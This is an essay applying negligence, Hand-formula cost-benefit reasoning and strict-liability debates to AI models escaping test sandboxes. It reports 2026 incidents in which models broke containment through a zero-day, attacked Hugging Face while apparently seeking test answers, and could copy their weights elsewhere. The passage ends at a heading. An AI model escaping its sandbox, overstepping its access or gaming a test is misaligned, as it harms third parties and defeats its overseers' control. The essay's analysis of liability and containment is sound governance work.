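# What counts as reasonable care when containing an AI system that may try to escape

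## Reasonable care and a hazard that looks for a way out

Reasonable care means the precautions a sensible person in the defendant's position would take. Courts in the United States, Britain and other common-law countries use the idea to decide who pays when one party's activity hurts another, and they call a failure to take such care negligence. Some AI systems now look for ways to get loose, at least during tests, unlike most things people have had to keep under control, such as water, chemicals and moored boats.

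Suppose a company tests how well its newest model can break into computers. It runs the model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else. The model gets out, enters the computers of a firm that has never dealt with the company, and damages them. The firm sues, and a court has to decide whether the company was careless.

Much of this has already happened. In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a barristers' commentary on the UK Human Rights Blog, describes the attack as one of a series of such episodes at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic.

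### What the injured firm has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. The claimant has to show that each is more likely than not.

Duty is usually the easiest element of negligence to establish. VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts*, a university textbook, describes it as the basic obligation not to cause harm or an unreasonable risk of harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. It does not depend on a contract, so the developer in the example owes it to the firm even though the firm never bought anything from the developer. The duty also covers a model that the developer uses only in-house, whereas the law on defective products will be hard to apply to a model that nobody has sold or distributed. According to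 Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today.

Breach means falling short of the standard of care, the level of precaution that the law requires in the situation. The standard is objective. The legal scholar Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a developer cannot defend itself by saying it had never heard of a commonly used technique, and that following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry lags behind. However, the law does not expect a developer to adopt research so new that few people have put it into practice.

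To prove causation, the firm must show that it would have escaped injury but for the developer's carelessness, and that the injury was not too remote or unforeseeable. The but-for part is hard to prove here because the developer can argue that one more safeguard would have made no difference, and this argument becomes more plausible the better the model is at finding ways out. Foreseeability is easier to prove because it concerns the general kind of harm, and the exact way the harm happened matters little. If the developer could have expected a model to break into someone's computers, the firm does not have to show that the developer could also have predicted whose computers or by what route.

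Finally, a negligence claim requires actual harm, so risky conduct alone is not enough. Bodily injury and property damage plainly count, but courts often dismiss claims for money lost without any physical damage (Choi notes that data-breach cases have become an exception). The firm therefore has a stronger claim for ruined equipment than for a week's lost sales. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should close this gap by extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

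### Burden, probability and loss

The deciding issue in most disputes about containment will be breach. The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a sunken barge.

The barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines while moving other barges, and soon afterwards it and five others broke loose. A tanker's propeller made a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but it sank because its attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The owner wanted compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner had also been careless.

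Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L.

None of the three is fixed. The danger rises when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and the burden includes more than money, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held that tying the barge up properly was not always enough, and that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

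Suppose a factory stores solvent next to a neighbour's field. The tank has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in any year, and cleaning the field would cost $500,000, so P × L is $5,000 a year. A wall around the tank would cost $2,000 a year and cut the chance of solvent reaching the field to 1 in 1,000. Because B is less than P × L, a factory that does not build the wall is negligent. (Strictly, B should be compared with the loss that the wall prevents, $4,500 a year, but the answer is the same.) Once the wall stands, the remaining expected loss is $500 a year. A second wall at another $2,000 a year would cost more than it could save, so the law of negligence does not require it. If solvent gets past the first wall anyway, the neighbour bears the loss, unless the activity is one of the few that carry strict liability, which makes the defendant liable for harm however much care it took.

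### When the hazard responds

The solvent is a passive hazard, meaning that it does not change its behaviour in response to precautions. The factory's engineer can look up how often such tanks leak, build the wall, and trust that the 1 in 1,000 figure will still be about right next year. If the wall has a crack two metres up, above any level the solvent could reach, the engineer can leave it alone.

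Here, an adversary is a contained system that searches for ways around barriers. It may try a great many routes, including ones that no accident would ever take, so flaws that an accident would never reach now matter. Repairing one flaw may only lead the system to search elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its staff blocked a route that its models had exploited and restarted the tests in early July 2026, and by July 8 the models had found new routes. P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, was never constant, but with an adversary it depends partly on the precautions themselves, and years without an incident are weaker evidence of its value.

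The contrast between water and an AI system can be overstated, because water also escapes through gaps that nobody knew about. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a Victorian case cited by the UK Human Rights Blog, the builders of a mill owner's reservoir found five blocked mineshafts in its bed. They did not know that the shafts were badly filled or that they connected with a neighbour's mine, which the water then flooded. But the water flowed where gravity took it, and a good enough survey of the ground would have shown its path. No equivalent survey exists for a large body of software that a capable model can probe for days.

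Developers use several kinds of protection against this. Containment means the technical and human measures that keep an AI system from affecting anything outside its assigned environment, and the sandbox is one of them. A monitor is software or staff that watches a model's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or stop it. A red team is a group of people or AI systems assigned to attack a defence to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming partly substitutes for the leak statistics used for the tank, because it gives the developer a rough estimate of P. That estimate is only as good as the red team's skill at attacking.

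The hardest weaknesses to plan for are zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker when they are exploited. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models used one to reach the internet. The barristers at the UK Human Rights Blog suggest that OpenAI may not have been negligent under English law if the flaw was not reasonably evident to it, and they compare the flaw to the old workings under the reservoir. The comparison gives OpenAI only limited help, because the company was testing whether its models could discover and exploit software flaws. It could not have known which flaw they would find, but it knew they might find one. In its favour, OpenAI seems to have underestimated how capable the models were, but that excuse becomes weaker each time it is used. The same commentary observes that the publicity around the first escapes may make later ones foreseeable.

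According to a commentary in Lawfare, OpenAI's own disclosure did not describe negligence or a misconfigured sandbox. Outsiders can do little to check such an account, so it matters how much a court may infer from the escape alone. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior compares the problem to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where the circumstances can establish fault without anyone examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan would go part of the way, letting a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. Breaking into a stranger's computers would seem to qualify. But careful drivers hardly ever run red lights, and nobody yet knows how often a carefully built sandbox fails against a strong model. Until that is known, an escape is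 a good reason to ask for the developer's records but weaker evidence of what they will show.

### Whether the model "wants" to get out

Negligence concerns the conduct of the people who built and ran the system, so it can apply whether or not the model wants to be free, even when the model is described as an adversary.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that other areas of law, including copyright, criminal law and free speech law, often make liability depend on what the actor intended. Present AI agents do not have intentions the way humans do, so such a rule could leave everybody who uses them immune. Ayres and Balkin propose applying objective standards of conduct, which negligence law has always used. In a shorter version of the argument, they add that the programs are not the responsible actors.

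The same reasoning defeats most versions of the defence that "the model did it". A defendant can sometimes avoid liability by pointing to an intervening act, something another party did between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Choi finds this argument much less persuasive when the other party is the defendant's own model. Even if nobody could have predicted the specific harm, the developer released a volatile system without proper controls. California has gone further with a statute that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

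A model's apparent reasons do matter in one respect, as evidence about P. OpenAI's models seem to have been trying to get the answers to a test, and there was no evident sign that escape was itself a goal. A developer that has seen its models search outside the permitted area when they are stuck on a task can better predict when the next attempt is likely, regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside them.

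### Three events that people call escape

News reports use "escape" for at least three different things, and the legal consequences differ.

A model can leave its sandbox without hurting anyone, for instance by reaching the internet when it should have had no connection. In that case there is nothing to sue over. But the developer has had a near miss, meaning that a defence failed without serious harm to outsiders, and would find it hard to claim later that it had no warning.

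A model can also enter a third party's systems. The third party is then injured, and the four elements apply. A model that leaves the sandbox will not inevitably get this far. In the time between, which was a matter of days in OpenAI's case, a monitor may catch the model and staff may stop it. A claimant can therefore allege two separate failures, one in the barrier and one in the monitoring.

A model can also escape by copying itself elsewhere. A model consists of a very large file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable machines. While the only copy is on the developer's computers, the developer can stop the model by switching it off, although programs it has planted elsewhere may keep running. Once a copy runs on somebody else's machines, the developer can no longer stop the model this way, and L could be far larger. The OpenAI incident was an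 escape in the first two senses.

A model can also stay contained while something it produces escapes. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined such a case two years before the 2026 incidents. In their example, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company might well be liable for its lack of precautions.

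### Why developers test with safeguards off

Testers have a sound reason for removing the safeguards from a model that can break into computers, though doing so may look careless in itself. A released model is normally trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block such requests or the replies to them. Testers who leave these safeguards on learn how often the model refuses, but not what it could do for a user who had found a way past the refusals. A developer needs to know what such a user could do in order to decide how strong the safeguards must be at release. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this explanation for running its cybersecurity tests without the usual classifiers.

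After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT's customers get. Running a capability test without these safeguards therefore raises P, perhaps enormously, when the developer is least sure what the model can do. Under Hand's formula, that justifies spending more on containment than would be reasonable for the same model with its safeguards on.

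The reason for switching off refusals does not apply to every safeguard. A monitor that only watches and alerts people does not change the measurement. One that halts the run at the first odd action could spoil it, which is an argument for letting staff decide whether to halt. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it used them on many of its training runs, but not on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A claimant would say that extending them to those tests would have been a small burden compared with the risk. The owner of the *Anna C* lost on much the same point, because nobody was aboard the barge, even though its lines were secure.

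## Theory: cost, risk and a hazard that searches

When the hazard is an adversary, P in Hand's formula also depends on how often the model gets to look for a way out. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show how much this changes what reasonable care requires.

### Ten thousand runs

Suppose each test run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in the sandbox, and an escape would do $10 million of damage to outsiders. One run then carries an expected loss of $1,000. A specialist offers to check the sandbox and close the gap for $100,000. A developer planning a single run can turn this down without being negligent, because the cost of the fix (B) is a hundred times the expected loss (P × L).

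Now suppose the developer plans 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others, the chance that all of them miss the gap is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore about 63%, and the expected loss is $6.3 million. Refusing the check is now plainly negligent. In fact the check is worth its price for any plan of 101 runs or more, since the overall chance of an escape then passes 1%. (The $6.3 million assumes that the developer stops after the first escape. If it carried on, and each escape did another $10 million of damage, the expected loss would be the full $10 million.)

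The court should weigh the cost of the check against the combined risk of every run it would have protected. The developer would prefer to focus on the one run that went wrong, because that run had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so.

The runs may also not be independent. Later runs may be able to use what earlier ones found, because something remained in a shared environment or because the developer trained the model on its successes. Suppose that escaping takes two discoveries, and that a run has a 1 in 100 chance of making each. A run that must make both itself escapes 1 time in 10,000, as before, and 500 such runs have about a 5% chance of producing an escape. If later runs can start from the first discovery, that chance rises to about 96%, even though the sandbox is no weaker and each run is no more capable. Wiping the environment between runs may therefore reduce the risk more than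 adding another barrier.

Dependence can sometimes help the developer instead. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so if a thousand runs have missed a gap, the next thousand may miss it for the same reason. Ten thousand runs might then amount to far fewer independent attempts. A developer could reasonably argue this, but it would need evidence that the runs were alike, and that evidence loses its value once the model or the task changes.

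### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely rely on one barrier. Suppose a sandbox has two layers, and each fails in 1 test programme out of 100. If they fail independently, both fail in 1 programme out of 10,000. With L still at $10 million, the expected loss is $1,000 per programme.

Now suppose that both layers depend on the same software, and that half a percent of the time this software has a flaw that opens both. Each layer still fails about 1 time in 100, with half of those failures caused by the shared flaw and half by the layer's own faults, so testing the layers separately would give the same results as before. But the layers now fail together about 1 time in 200, which makes the expected loss about $50,000.

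A third layer built on the same software would reduce the expected loss by only about $250, because the flaw would open that layer too. A third layer built differently, with the same 1 in 100 failure rate, would cut the expected loss to about $500. Both might cost the same to build. A court therefore learns very little from the number of layers unless the developer also explains what they have in common.

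An adversary is much more likely than solvent to reach the shared flaw, and a single discovery would then get it through everything.

### Stopping an escape early

Precautions can also lower L. Suppose an escaped model does $10 million of damage if it runs for a week but only $1 million if staff stop it within an hour. For the 10,000 runs above, fast shutdown reduces the expected loss from $6.3 million to about $630,000, so a monitoring team that costs $1 million is well worth the money. Fast shutdown also does not require staff to know in advance which gap the model will use, which is a large advantage when the gap may be a zero-day vulnerability.

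A court can measure how long a developer takes to realise that its system caused a breach. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Any estimate of L should account for a delay like that, whether or not the sandbox was adequate.

But the value of monitoring depends on the other precautions. If the $100,000 check had already cut the chance of an escape from 63% to 1%, fast shutdown would save only $90,000, and reasonable care under Hand's formula would no longer require a $1 million team. The developer could be wrong about the check, though, and a team that can stop an escape is partly insurance against that. Monitoring can also share a flaw with the barrier it backs up, and it helps least in the worst case, when the model has copied itself to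 machines the developer does not control.

### The 37% rule

Economists have studied a related question, how much a firm should spend to protect its data. An influential answer came from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their formula, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) is the probability after the firm spends z dollars. L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. (If a contained model searches on every run, that chance is close to one, and L means nearly what it meant for Hand.) The net benefit of spending z is

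[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

Under Hand's test, applied a dollar at a time, the firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar spent on security does less good than the one before. For two families of curves with this property, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and is often much less. In one of their examples, the expected loss is $400,000, and spending $100,000 cuts it in half. The next dollar would save less than a dollar, so the firm should stop at $100,000, which is 25% of the expected loss.

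A developer's expert witness might find this ceiling on spending useful. If the expected loss from 10,000 runs is $6.3 million, the ceiling is about $2.3 million, so a developer that spent $3 million on its sandbox would seem to have done more than enough.

That would be a weak defence, mainly because the formula includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose the developer bears $1 million of the $10 million loss and strangers bear the rest. If the developer considered only its own share, it would put the ceiling at about $230,000. Negligence law exists largely to make it take the other $9 million into account. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the formula, describes an extended version that includes outsiders' losses.

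Several of Gordon and Loeb's other assumptions also fit badly. They excluded catastrophic losses. They assumed a single threat that the firm cannot influence, whereas a developer decides how capable a model to test and how many times to run it. They treated spending as smooth, with no large fixed costs, although a separate network has to be built before it protects anything. Their model also covers only one period, so an attacker cannot search, learn and try again. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* dropped the one-period assumption and found a higher efficient level of security, but because of the cost of capital, not because attackers learn.

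The 37% figure also depends on the shape of the curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that satisfy all the original conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings the figure close to 100%. The curves that do this describe a risk that the firm can remove completely, or almost completely, for a finite price. Closing a known gap in a sandbox seems closer to this case than to one of gradually diminishing returns. Mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to many other curves, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that it does not always hold. Willemson's more serious objection is that there is no reason to think the two original families of curves match a real defence.

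Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may do best to spend nothing on protecting its most vulnerable data. In one of their examples, spending stops being worthwhile once the chance of a successful attack passes roughly 70%. That may be sensible for a firm's own files, but a developer whose sandbox is too vulnerable to be worth securing can also choose not to run the model in it, an option the formula leaves out.

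The reasoning about marginal spending still holds. Whether a developer spent 20% or 60% of the expected loss matters much less than whether it left out a particular precaution that would have saved more than it cost. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extend the formula to spending that lowers both the probability of a breach and the damage, which is closer to a developer's choice between a stronger sandbox and faster shutdown.

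### The missing probability

The value of P in all of these calculations was invented. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities in their formula. The problem is harder for a newly trained model, because nobody has observed its behavior before.

A clean record is limited evidence that containment will hold. If a developer makes 1,000 independent runs without an escape, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, since a rate that high would produce a clean record about one time in twenty. The developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to support the example's rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. Even those runs would be evidence only about that model, in that sandbox, on those tasks. The next model may be better at searching, and the developer cannot tell from the old runs how much better.

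A court can still make some progress by using the formula to work out how likely an escape must be to justify a precaution. A $100,000 check that would prevent a $10 million loss is worthwhile if the chance of an escape over the whole programme is above 1%. The judge only needs to know whether the chance is above 1%, and experts may agree on that even if they disagree about whether it is 5% or 60%. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the method is not much help because experts would probably be guessing whether the chance is above it.

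### How many runs are too many

Even a court that knew P might have trouble with a developer that was careful on every run but made too many of them.

The classic account of this problem is *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, by the economist Shavell (1980). Drivers who always drive carefully will still hit a pedestrian now and then, and under a negligence rule they owe nothing when they do. So they have no reason to count the danger to pedestrians when they decide how far to drive, and some will go out on a whim. Under strict liability they pay for every accident, so they drive carefully and also skip trips that are not worth the risk. Businesses behave in much the same way. If careful taxi firms do not pay for accidents, fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

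For a developer, the activity is running the model. Suppose the developer has taken every precaution worth taking, and each further run still carries $100 of expected harm to outsiders. If another run is worth $40 to the developer, it will go ahead under a negligence rule but not under strict liability, even though the run creates an expected net loss of $60 for society in either case.

Shavell's argument is limited because it assumes that courts can always tell whether someone took due care and that lawsuits cost nothing. Shavell also proves that when victims can affect the risk, no liability rule based on care and harm gets both sides to choose the right level of activity. If drivers always pay, for example, pedestrians who take due care have no reason to walk less. The better rule is then the one that controls whichever side's activity matters more. For escapes this choice seems easy,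 because a developer can do fewer runs, whereas a company like Hugging Face can hardly be expected to do less business online in case someone else's test goes wrong.

American courts impose strict liability for some dangerous activities, such as blasting. According to Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, they generally require the activity to be highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and to be uncommon. Shavell considers the second requirement a mistake. Ramakrishnan points out that the more developers have models with dangerous capabilities, the harder it becomes to call developing them abnormal. Strict liability could therefore become harder to establish as the number of possible escapes rises.

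### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil applies the activity-level argument to AI by comparing a developer to someone who runs a person over with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, Weil expects that a developer that does all the standard testing will usually escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so following best practice may not be enough. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to frontier AI, as courts do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

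Under strict liability, the court would also not have to estimate P. The developer, which knows more about the model than any judge, would have to estimate it when deciding whether to go ahead. The developer could also no longer argue that one more safeguard would have made no difference. An injured firm would have to show that the escaped model caused the damage, but not which precaution would have prevented it.

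Porcaro made a similar case after the OpenAI incident. Porcaro argued that because developers themselves describe their safeguards as imperfect, advanced AI poses a risk to computer systems that care cannot fully remove, which is the usual reason for calling an activity ultrahazardous. If courts agreed, juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what a reasonable developer would have done. Porcaro admits that the claim is far from certain to succeed. Courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten physical harm, but escapes so far have typically led to stolen data.

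A legislature could settle the question, at least for the largest disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Developers could not use the defense that a model "acted on its own". Existing negligence claims would remain available and would still be the main route for a firm that suffered $10 million of damage.

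### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan denies that negligence law is as narrow as Weil suggests. A court can find it careless to carry on an activity at all if nobody could do it without unreasonable risk. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts do not review how far someone chose to drive, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan sees no such acceptance of the risks of releasing an AI system that may do something dangerous and unpredictable.

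This is a good answer to the claim that courts cannot question the decision to test, but a weaker one on the number of tests. A judge could well say that a developer should never have run a certain model in a certain sandbox, but is unlikely to say that 6,000 runs were reasonable and 10,000 were not. Negligence law controls the number of runs indirectly, because a longer programme justifies more precautions, as the example of the $100,000 check showed. But once the developer has taken every precaution worth taking, further runs do not add to its liability.

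Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm they do, even though they cannot collect payment for all the good. A developer that had to pay whenever somebody misused medical information would make its model refuse too many honest questions. Most of Ramakrishnan's examples involve models that the public uses, and the objection is weaker for an escape from an internal test. But such tests also benefit people outside the company, and if strict liability made them expensive enough, a developer might test less and release the model anyway, which could be worse for everyone.

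Shavell's answer is to combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular request, and that nobody could administer one precise enough to do so. That objection seems right for millions of conversations with users but weaker for safety tests, because a government could choose the tests it wanted and pay for them.

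Disasters too large for the developer to pay for raise a different problem. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose between three safety programmes. Under strict liability the most it can lose is its $5 billion, which gives the following costs in millions of dollars:

| Safety programme | Price | Risk of disaster | Price plus developer's own expected loss | Price plus everyone's expected loss |
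|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money chooses the basic programme, because that costs it the least, at $60 million. Under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme, the developer adopts it, because it can do so for $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. Negligence therefore does better than strict liability in this example, which to that extent supports Ramakrishnan. But the comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, and if courts required it, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy.

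Weil recognises the same problem and proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss. When a model does modest harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the catastrophe it risked. By Weil's own arithmetic, the proposal depends heavily on such near misses being common. If a thousand occur for every real catastrophe, the payments can cover harm a thousand times larger than any insurer could bear, but if only ten occur, the limit is ten times larger. Courts would also have to estimate the size of the risk, which again requires the missing P.

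On causation, Ramakrishnan answers that courts already help claimants who have strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. A developer that left out an obvious barrier could therefore lose even if nobody can prove that the barrier would have held.

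Both rules can discourage a developer from looking for problems, since a future claimant could use a careful record of near misses as evidence. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse, because under negligence a developer can use the same record to show that it was careful. Ramakrishnan does not think tort law is enough under either rule, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' precautions before harm happens.

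Choi defends negligence because it focuses on the people who build AI systems and what they did. Strict liability is supposed to make developers use what they know about preventing harm. If they don't know how to prevent it at a reasonable cost, Choi argues, strict liability only punishes them. This objection seems weaker for containment, because a developer that doesn't know how to contain a model can wait or make fewer runs, and Shavell's argument is that strict liability would lead it to do so. Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for release should prefer strict liability.

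Choi also suggests that courts could judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. That would give developers room to disagree about methods while still catching obviously unacceptable practices. This approach looks risky for containment, because only a few companies test the most capable models, and their customs could easily lag behind what the models can do. For example, leaving monitoring off during a certain kind of test would be customary if every developer did it.

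Courts and legislatures can apply different liability rules to different cases. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the use of AI and the kind of harm. If strict liability belongs anywhere in AI, escapes from internal tests are a good candidate, at least when the damage is moderate. The victims are strangers to the developer, which decides how many tests to run and can usually afford to pay. The bankruptcy argument against strict liability is strongest for the largest disasters, because developers are least likely to be able to pay for them. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply strict liability only above its catastrophe threshold. For property damage, that threshold is $1 billion, which the richest developers could still pay.

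## Court decisions: harm done through another's act

A careless developer can still try to avoid liability by arguing that the model did the damage. Courts heard similar arguments long before AI existed, from defendants who had left a door unlocked or a prisoner unguarded and then blamed whoever took advantage. Most such intervening acts do not affect the defendant's liability. One that does relieve the defendant of liability is called a superseding cause.

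### The danger the precaution was for

The clearest American rule is section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Restatements do not bind courts, but courts often adopt them. Under section 449, if the defendant's conduct was careless partly because someone might act in a certain way, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it was a crime.

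For example, suppose a caretaker forgets to lock a block of flats, and a thief walks in and takes a tenant's computer. Leaving the door unlocked was careless because a thief might come in, so the theft does not excuse the caretaker. If the caretaker instead leaves a heavy toolbox on the stairs, and one visitor throws it at another in a quarrel, the caretaker is probably not responsible for the harm. Leaving the toolbox there was careless because somebody might trip over it, and the throw had very little to do with that risk.

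The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) divides the rule between two sections. Section 19, on breach, says that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. Section 34 limits the extent of liability when an independent act also helped to cause the harm. The defendant is then liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful.

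Under these rules, the developer of an escaped model has a weak excuse if it blames the harm on the model's own act. Developers sandbox a model that can break into computers because it might otherwise break into somebody's. If the developer built the sandbox carelessly and the model then broke into someone's computers, the break-in is the same hazard that made the work careless. But the rule only helps a claimant who can show that the developer was careless.

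Judges have also disagreed about how likely the intervening act has to be.

### Seven trainees and a yacht

The leading English case is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Young offenders from a borstal, a training institution for those aged 15 to 20, were working on an island in Poole Harbour. On the night of 21 September 1962, the three officers in charge went to bed, against their instructions. Seven of the offenders escaped, took a yacht and ran it into the claimant's yacht, which they then boarded and damaged further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from borstals before.

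The Home Office argued that its officers could never owe the public a duty to stop trainees doing damage, partly because nobody is liable for the wrongs of another adult who is not acting on their behalf. Lord Reid replied that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness, which they knew would probably lead to damage of this kind. A majority of the judges let the case go to trial. They decided only the point of law, on assumed facts, so the decision shows that a custodian can owe this duty but not what a careful custodian has to do.

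Lord Reid held that a human act between the carelessness and the loss must have been "very likely to happen" if the defendant is to be liable, and that a foreseeable possibility is not enough. He gave the example of a lottery ticket, whose buyer can foresee that it may win a big prize, though nobody would call that the probable result of buying it. A developer could likewise argue that an escape was not the probable result of a single test run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. But 10,000 such runs will probably produce at least one escape, so the answer may depend on whether the court considers the single run or all of them together.

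Lord Diplock would have limited the duty more narrowly, to people with property near the place of detention that the trainees were likely to take or damage while avoiding immediate recapture. Everyone runs some risk of crime, including by offenders the state has lawfully released, so he thought it arbitrary to compensate only the victims of escapers unless the escape had exposed them to a particular extra risk.

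That limit is hard to apply to a computer network. A boat was presumably the only way off the island, so the boat owners were the obvious victims, but a model on the internet is near everyone. A court might look at the model's task instead of its location. If a model went looking for the answers to a test, as OpenAI's models seem to have done, a company that hosts AI datasets could argue that it was in much the same position as the yacht's owner. A bakery whose website the model happened to damage would have a weaker claim.

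The Home Office had a protection that a developer lacks, because the judges did not want to second-guess its policy of giving borstal trainees some freedom in the belief that this would help to reform them. They discussed an open borstal with some 290 trainees, which had 172 escapes in a year. A county court had found the authorities negligent after two trainees, one of whom had escaped three times before, got out and damaged a truck. Lord Diplock thought the county court was wrong, because Parliament had left the choice between open and closed institutions to officials. Lord Reid would have accepted its decision only if the officials had behaved so unreasonably that they had failed in their statutory duty.

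Parliament has not given AI developers this kind of discretion. Lord Diplock was also concerned that a custodian's duty to the detainee might conflict with its duty to the neighbours, but a developer has no legal duty to its model. A court would still weigh the benefits of testing when deciding what care was reasonable.

American law also recognises custodians' duties. Section 41 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists custody among the relationships that can oblige one party to control another. Even without that rule, a developer may owe a duty because it created the danger by building and running the model.

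### Squatters and vandals

Defendants have won some of these cases. In *Lamb v Camden London Borough Council* (1981), the council's contractors broke a water main, and the water undermined a house so badly that the tenant left. Squatters moved in and did about £30,000 of damage. The Court of Appeal held that the council did not have to pay for the squatters' damage, though the judges gave different reasons. Lord Denning treated it as a question of policy, and thought the owner should have secured and insured the house. Lord Justice Oliver suggested that a court might hold a defendant with no control over the intruders liable only if their conduct was close to inevitable. Lord Justice Watkins relied largely on an instinctive feeling that the damage was too remote.

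In *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987), the retailer Littlewoods had bought an empty cinema in Scotland to replace with a supermarket. Vandals got in and started a fire, which spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that Littlewoods was not liable, because the cinema was not an unusual fire hazard and neither the company nor the police knew that intruders had tried to start fires there before. Lord Goff began from the rule that people have no general duty to stop strangers from harming others. His exceptions included cases where the defendant controls the wrongdoer or has carelessly created a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off.

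Both exceptions seem to describe a developer. Camden had no control over the squatters and Littlewoods had none over the vandals, whereas a developer trains the model, gives it a task and a computer to run on, and can usually switch it off. The fact in *Littlewoods* most useful to a developer is that the company didn't know about the earlier fires. A developer whose models had never tried to leave a sandbox could make a similar argument, but not after its first near miss.

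These two cases may be more helpful to other defendants. For example, an escaped model might use a company's poorly secured server to reach someone else. That company would not have controlled the model or brought it there.

### Victims nobody could name

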